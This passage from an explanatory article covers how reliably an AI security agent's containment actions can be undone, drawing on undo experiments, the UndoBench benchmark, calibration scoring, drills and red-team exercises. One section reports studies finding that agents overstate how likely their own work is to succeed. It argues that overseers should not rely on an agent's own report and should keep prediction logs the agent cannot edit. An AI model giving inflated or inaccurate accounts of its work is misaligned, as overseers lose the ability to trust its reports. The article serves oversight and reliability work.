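The merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only what the agent changed. Waghmare and Sufi tried each combination on four versions of the file and got the same result every time. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's edit in all eight trials that included one.

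Similar problems turned up in Git. The documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) worked in ordinary cases. When a merge of two lines of work was pending, the undo restored the files but lost the markers Git uses to record that a merge is in progress. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

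In the database experiment, an agent's tool created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the undo dropped the table along with the row. The database then matched its original state, so a test that compared the two states would have passed despite the lost row.

An undo therefore has to remove the mistaken change and also keep legitimate work done afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi chose these scenarios to probe particular claims and ran most of them on only two sample texts, so the results show that later work does get lost, but not how often.

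Other people may also change an account after an agent does. Suppose an agent saves a payroll clerk's permissions at 14:30 and disables her account. At 14:50 an administrator removes the clerk's access to supplier payments because she is changing jobs. An undo at 15:10 that writes back the saved permissions restores that access.

Checking that nothing has changed would catch this case but could miss another. Suppose an analyst confirms at 14:50 that the clerk's password was stolen and decides the account should stay disabled. The directory entry is still as the agent left it, and the analyst's decision is recorded only in the incident notes, so an agent has to read both before it re-enables anything. It also has to check immediately before it writes, since the Amazon outage began with a check that had gone out of date. Waghmare and Sufi did not test two people writing at the same moment.

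They also ran browser experiments relevant to another common containment step, ending a user's sessions. They closed a tab that held unsaved text, then reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain box, but Safari did not. All three lost text in a rich editor, the kind with formatting buttons. A test on one employee's browser is therefore weak evidence of what a colleague would lose.

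### UndoBench and the missing reply

An agent also needs to know whether its command worked. The main fault tested in *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is a lost acknowledgement, where the server makes the change but its reply never reaches the agent. An agent that assumes the command failed and tries again may charge a customer twice.

Each trial is a pair of runs with the same task and settings, one normal and one with the fault. This separates agents that can't recover from agents that couldn't do the task in the first place:

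conditional recovery = pairs that succeed both ways / pairs that succeed without the fault

The main study had 2,880 pairs of runs, each with one normal run and one run with a fault, across 12 business tasks such as renewing a subscription or migrating a database. Agents succeeded in 2,406 of the normal runs (83.5%). In 1,124 of those 2,406 pairs, they also succeeded in the run with the fault, a conditional recovery rate of 46.7%. Agents that simply retried produced duplicate effects in 53.3% of trials.

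The main study used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are far less capable than current frontier models. With simple retries, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 did worse than the small models, recovering in only 21% and 22% of the pairs they could otherwise complete. The reason is unclear.

Adding server support for idempotency keys helped most. An idempotency key is a label on a request that lets a server recognise a repeat and ignore it. Only three of the 12 tasks used a service that supported these keys. When Sah and colleagues extended support to all 12, the newer models' recovery rate rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates.

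The timing of the fault also mattered. The table gives conditional recovery for the two newer models on four of the tasks.

| When the fault strikes | Simple retry | Retry with a key | Check first, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anything changes | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the reply | 43% | 46% | 75% |

Despite its name, UndoBench mostly measures whether an agent can finish a task after a fault, not whether it can undo what it did. Sah and colleagues did not test faults that occur during the undo itself, which is the case operators would most want to know about.

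Lost replies matter more for some containment actions than for others. If an agent retries after a lost reply, enabling an account twice does no harm, but resetting a password twice can cancel the new password an analyst has just read out to the user. An agent that gets no reply to an isolation order might conclude that the order failed and switch the machine off, destroying the memory that isolation would have preserved. It should check the machine's state first, though "not isolated" may only mean "not yet", because Defender keeps trying to isolate an offline machine for up to three days.

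### A prediction before every action

An organisation can test its agent's estimates on its own systems if the agent records those estimates before it acts. Each record must include the undo route, the time to restore, the expected residue and a probability, and must be kept in a log the agent cannot edit. The entries below are invented.

| Entry | Disabling a payroll clerk's account | Isolating an office laptop |
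|---|---|---|
| Undo route | The analyst on shift enables the account; if no analyst can sign in, the holder of the emergency account does | The analyst on shift releases the laptop; if it does not respond, a technician runs the release script on it |
| Time to restore | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Expected residue | Unsaved work, one missed timesheet transfer | One interrupted upload |
| Probability that the undo meets both predictions | 90% | 85% |
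| What somebody else checks afterwards | The clerk can sign in and send a file; scheduled jobs have run; permissions are right, including changes made in the meantime | The user can reach shared files; the laptop still reports to Defender; the evidence copies open |

The probability must refer to an event that somebody can later mark as true or false. An example is "a 90% chance that the clerk works normally within 20 minutes of the decision to undo, with no residue beyond this list", whereas "90% reversible" doesn't specify an event.

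Whoever checks whether an undo worked should not rely on the agent's own report. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate how likely agents built on the same model were to succeed at each of 100 programming tasks. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at 22% of the tasks, but after reviewing the finished work, it put the chance of success at 77% on average. GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 were also overconfident.

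Asking a different model may not solve this. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2 Codex, statistically adjusting the estimates to fit past results worked much better. An organisation can make that adjustment only if it has kept records of its predictions and their results, which is a good reason to keep them even while the predictions are poor.

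These were programming tasks, and the models are no longer the newest. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of how well agents predict whether containment can be undone. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence exceeded the success rate. It suggests using confidence numbers to rank cases, but not as probabilities until they are recalibrated.

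At first, it is safest to log the probability without using it to make decisions. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) does this: it gets the estimate by asking a separate question, and the agent doing the task never sees the answer. Once the estimates have proved reliable, the measured recovery times and residue can be used to calculate how sure an agent should be before it acts.

### Scoring the probabilities

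The Brier score, which Canale used for alerts, works equally well for undos. With *p* as the stated probability, *y* as 1 if the undo met its prediction and 0 if it did not, and *N* as the number of undos:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Suppose an agent's actions are undone ten times, and eight of the undos go as predicted.

| What the agent stated beforehand | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
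| 95% every time | (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.95²) / 10 | 0.183 |
| 80% every time | (8 × 0.20² + 2 × 0.80²) / 10 | 0.160 |
| 95% for the eight that worked, 30% for the two that failed | (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.30²) / 10 | 0.020 |

If an agent gives each of ten undos an 80% chance of success and eight succeed, it is perfectly calibrated, but it has given no warning of which two would fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends the Brier score, where lower is better, because it penalises an agent both for stating the wrong probabilities and for failing to distinguish undos that will work from those that won't.

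Exaggerating does not pay on average. If the true chance of success is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The agent cannot change the first part, and the second is smallest when the agent states the true chance. Hathidara (2026) used this property to train a small model while it played text-based household games, as described in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. After training, its confidence at the first step predicted which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much worse at separating good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A security agent with the same weakness might learn that old servers are hard to restore but fail to detect when a particular restoration is going wrong.

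The score is less useful when failures are rare. If 1% of undos fail and the agent predicts 0.1%, it understates the risk tenfold, yet its expected score is only about 1% worse than a perfectly calibrated agent's. Counting rare failures directly is better, but it takes many trials.

### Drills, including one without the usual administrators

Real mistakes are too rare and too unpleasant to be the only tests of an undo. An organisation can also set up test accounts and machines, have the agent contain them through its normal route, and time how long staff take to undo the action.

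A test account should have the same roles and links to outside services as a real one, along with a scheduled job, or the test will miss most of what the undo fails to restore. Someone should also change the account's permissions while it is disabled, to see whether the undo preserves the change. Tests of network isolation should include a laptop at an employee's home, connected through the company VPN, since that is where a release from isolation is most likely to get stuck.

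The most valuable drill is probably the one in which the usual administrators are locked out. It need not put them at risk:

1. The agent disables a test administrator's account that has the same roles and syncs between directories in the same way as the real ones.
2. The usual administrators stay out of it, but their accounts remain on in case the drill goes wrong.
3. Someone on shift fetches the emergency credentials, signs in and re-enables the test account.
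4. The clock stops when the test administrator can do an administrative task, not when the directory reads "enabled".

Microsoft advises organisations to test emergency accounts at least every 90 days, and again when IT staff change. The test should confirm that the accounts can sign in and perform administrative tasks, and that using them sets off an alert. Microsoft also recommends keeping emergency access to a company's own servers independent of emergency access to its cloud, so each needs its own drill. In *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, Microsoft warns that an organisation that skips testing may find out during a crisis that the credentials have expired or that somebody has disabled the accounts.

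Microsoft tells organisations to warn their monitoring staff before a test. That is sensible, but people respond faster when they expect a drill. An occasional drill that only one manager knows about will give a more realistic estimate of the time to restore.

### What sixty clean drills prove

If every drill succeeds, the failure rate may still be well above zero. Suppose each undo fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* drills is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the largest *p* for which that chance is at least 5%:

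(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, calls this the rule of three.

| Drills without a failure | Failure rate they still allow | Time needed at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 14 months |
| 300 | 1% | Almost 6 years |
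| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost 58 years |

A company that reverses 500 containment actions a year could pass 60 drills in a row and still see 25 failed undos that year. One failure in the 60 drills would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 5% to nearly 8%. If staff then fix the fault, they should restart the count from zero, because the earlier drills tested a different system.

A script could run 3,000 drills on test accounts overnight, but they would not be independent. If the directory server is healthy that night, all of them will probably pass, but that won't show whether the undo works when the server is unhealthy. UndoBench has the same problem. Sah and colleagues ran thousands of trials on only 12 separate tasks, and they acknowledge that repeating a task does not add to that number.

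The rule of three is too crude for very few trials, and the exact formula is better. Waghmare and Sufi's merge kept the colleague's separate paragraph in all four trials. Even if those trials had been independent, four successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

### Ordinary days and actions nobody took

The bound also assumes that the drills resemble the cases that matter. Facebook had long prepared for disasters with "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline (Facebook, 2021). On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected all its data centres from one another after a bug in an audit tool kept the tool from blocking it. The normal and backup routes into the network both failed, and many of the internal repair tools stopped working. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where security measures slowed them further.

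Facebook's drills helped once the network was back, because staff had practised bringing services up gradually to avoid a damaging surge. But Facebook had never simulated losing the entire network between its data centres, so the drills had not prepared staff for being unable to reach the services.

Organisations can test an undo under less ordinary conditions by holding separate drills on pay day, at three in the morning and while the VPN is down. However, they can only plan drills for conditions they think of, and an undo is most likely to fail under conditions that nobody anticipated.

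Prediction records cover only actions that the agent took. If it isolates laptops by itself but refers every decision about a server to a person, 500 successful releases are no evidence about servers. If it acts only when it predicts at least a 90% chance of a successful undo, nobody learns whether its 60% predictions were too low. Even the actions it takes are rarely a fair sample, since analysts quickly reverse false alarms but may leave a correctly isolated laptop alone for weeks. Drills can supply some of the missing evidence if some targets are picked at random from the asset register, including machines the agent would not act on. For an important server, the drill can use a copy.

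### Asking the attacker

None of these drills can show whether a containment action would alert an intruder, because no intruder is using the test account. A red team, which attacks an organisation with its permission, can report whether it noticed the action.

CISA ran two such exercises at the same time and published the results in August 2026. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how defenders at a water utility took compromised machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At a government services organisation, nobody responded, and the red team read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed. A real intruder might well do the same, and a log of the defenders' own actions would not have shown why the red team was reading the email.

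*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the utility kept the attempts from going further. That can be true only of the early attempts, because CISA's advisory, quoted in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026), states that the red team achieved "full domain compromise" at both organisations. Quick isolation did not remove every way in. For a tip-off test, it would be useful to record when the attackers realised they had lost each machine, how they could tell, and what they changed as a result.

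European financial firms already have a procedure that could produce such a record. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how to run simulated attacks on live production systems. Under the *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the defenders write their own timeline of events. The attackers write a separate report, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) makes the two reports the basis for replaying the attack together. A joint exercise, called purple teaming, is now mandatory, according to NVISO's *What's new for TIBER-EU?* (2025). If the attackers' timeline included the moment they suspected detection, the two sides could match it to a particular containment action.

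A red team is an imperfect substitute for a real attacker. It works under rules, so it will not wipe a hospital's disks because a connection dropped. It also knows that the exercise will end, so it has less reason to go quiet for a month. Exercises can reveal that an action is conspicuous, but an action the red team misses may still alert a real attacker. An organisation that holds two exercises a year will never have enough of them to put a useful upper bound on that risk.

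### Finding out which evidence is missing

Lost evidence is equally easy to overlook, because investigators don't know to look for a trace they have never seen. A red-team exercise helps because the red team has its own log of what it did. Reviewers who haven't seen the log can try to reconstruct the attack from the evidence that survived the agent's response. If the log lists 40 actions and the reviewers find 31, nine are missing from the surviving evidence or were overlooked.

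Some of the nine may never have left a trace on any system. To distinguish them from those whose traces the response destroyed, the organisers can run the exercise on virtual machines and secretly copy each one's memory and disk just before the agent acts. Reviewers then examine both the copies and what the agent left behind. Evidence that appears only in the copies is what the response destroyed. The comparison works like UndoBench's paired runs, and it also tests whether the agent's record listed the loss as expected residue, as it should have.

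Published examples of such a review are hard to find. The nearest practice is CISA's SILENTSHIELD assessment, in which its red team breaks in and CISA then works with the defenders on what they detected and missed. *CISA Red Team's Operations Against a Federal Civilian Executive Branch Organization*, thenote.app's summary of one such assessment at a federal agency, lists inefficient log collection among the findings. That finding concerns evidence the agency was slow to gather, but the same outside team could also look for evidence that the agency's response destroyed.

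After a real intrusion, independent reviewers can still check whether anyone copied a machine's memory before a rebuild and whether the copies open. They have no log from the attacker to compare the copies with, so if the memory is gone, they can report that it is missing but not what it contained.
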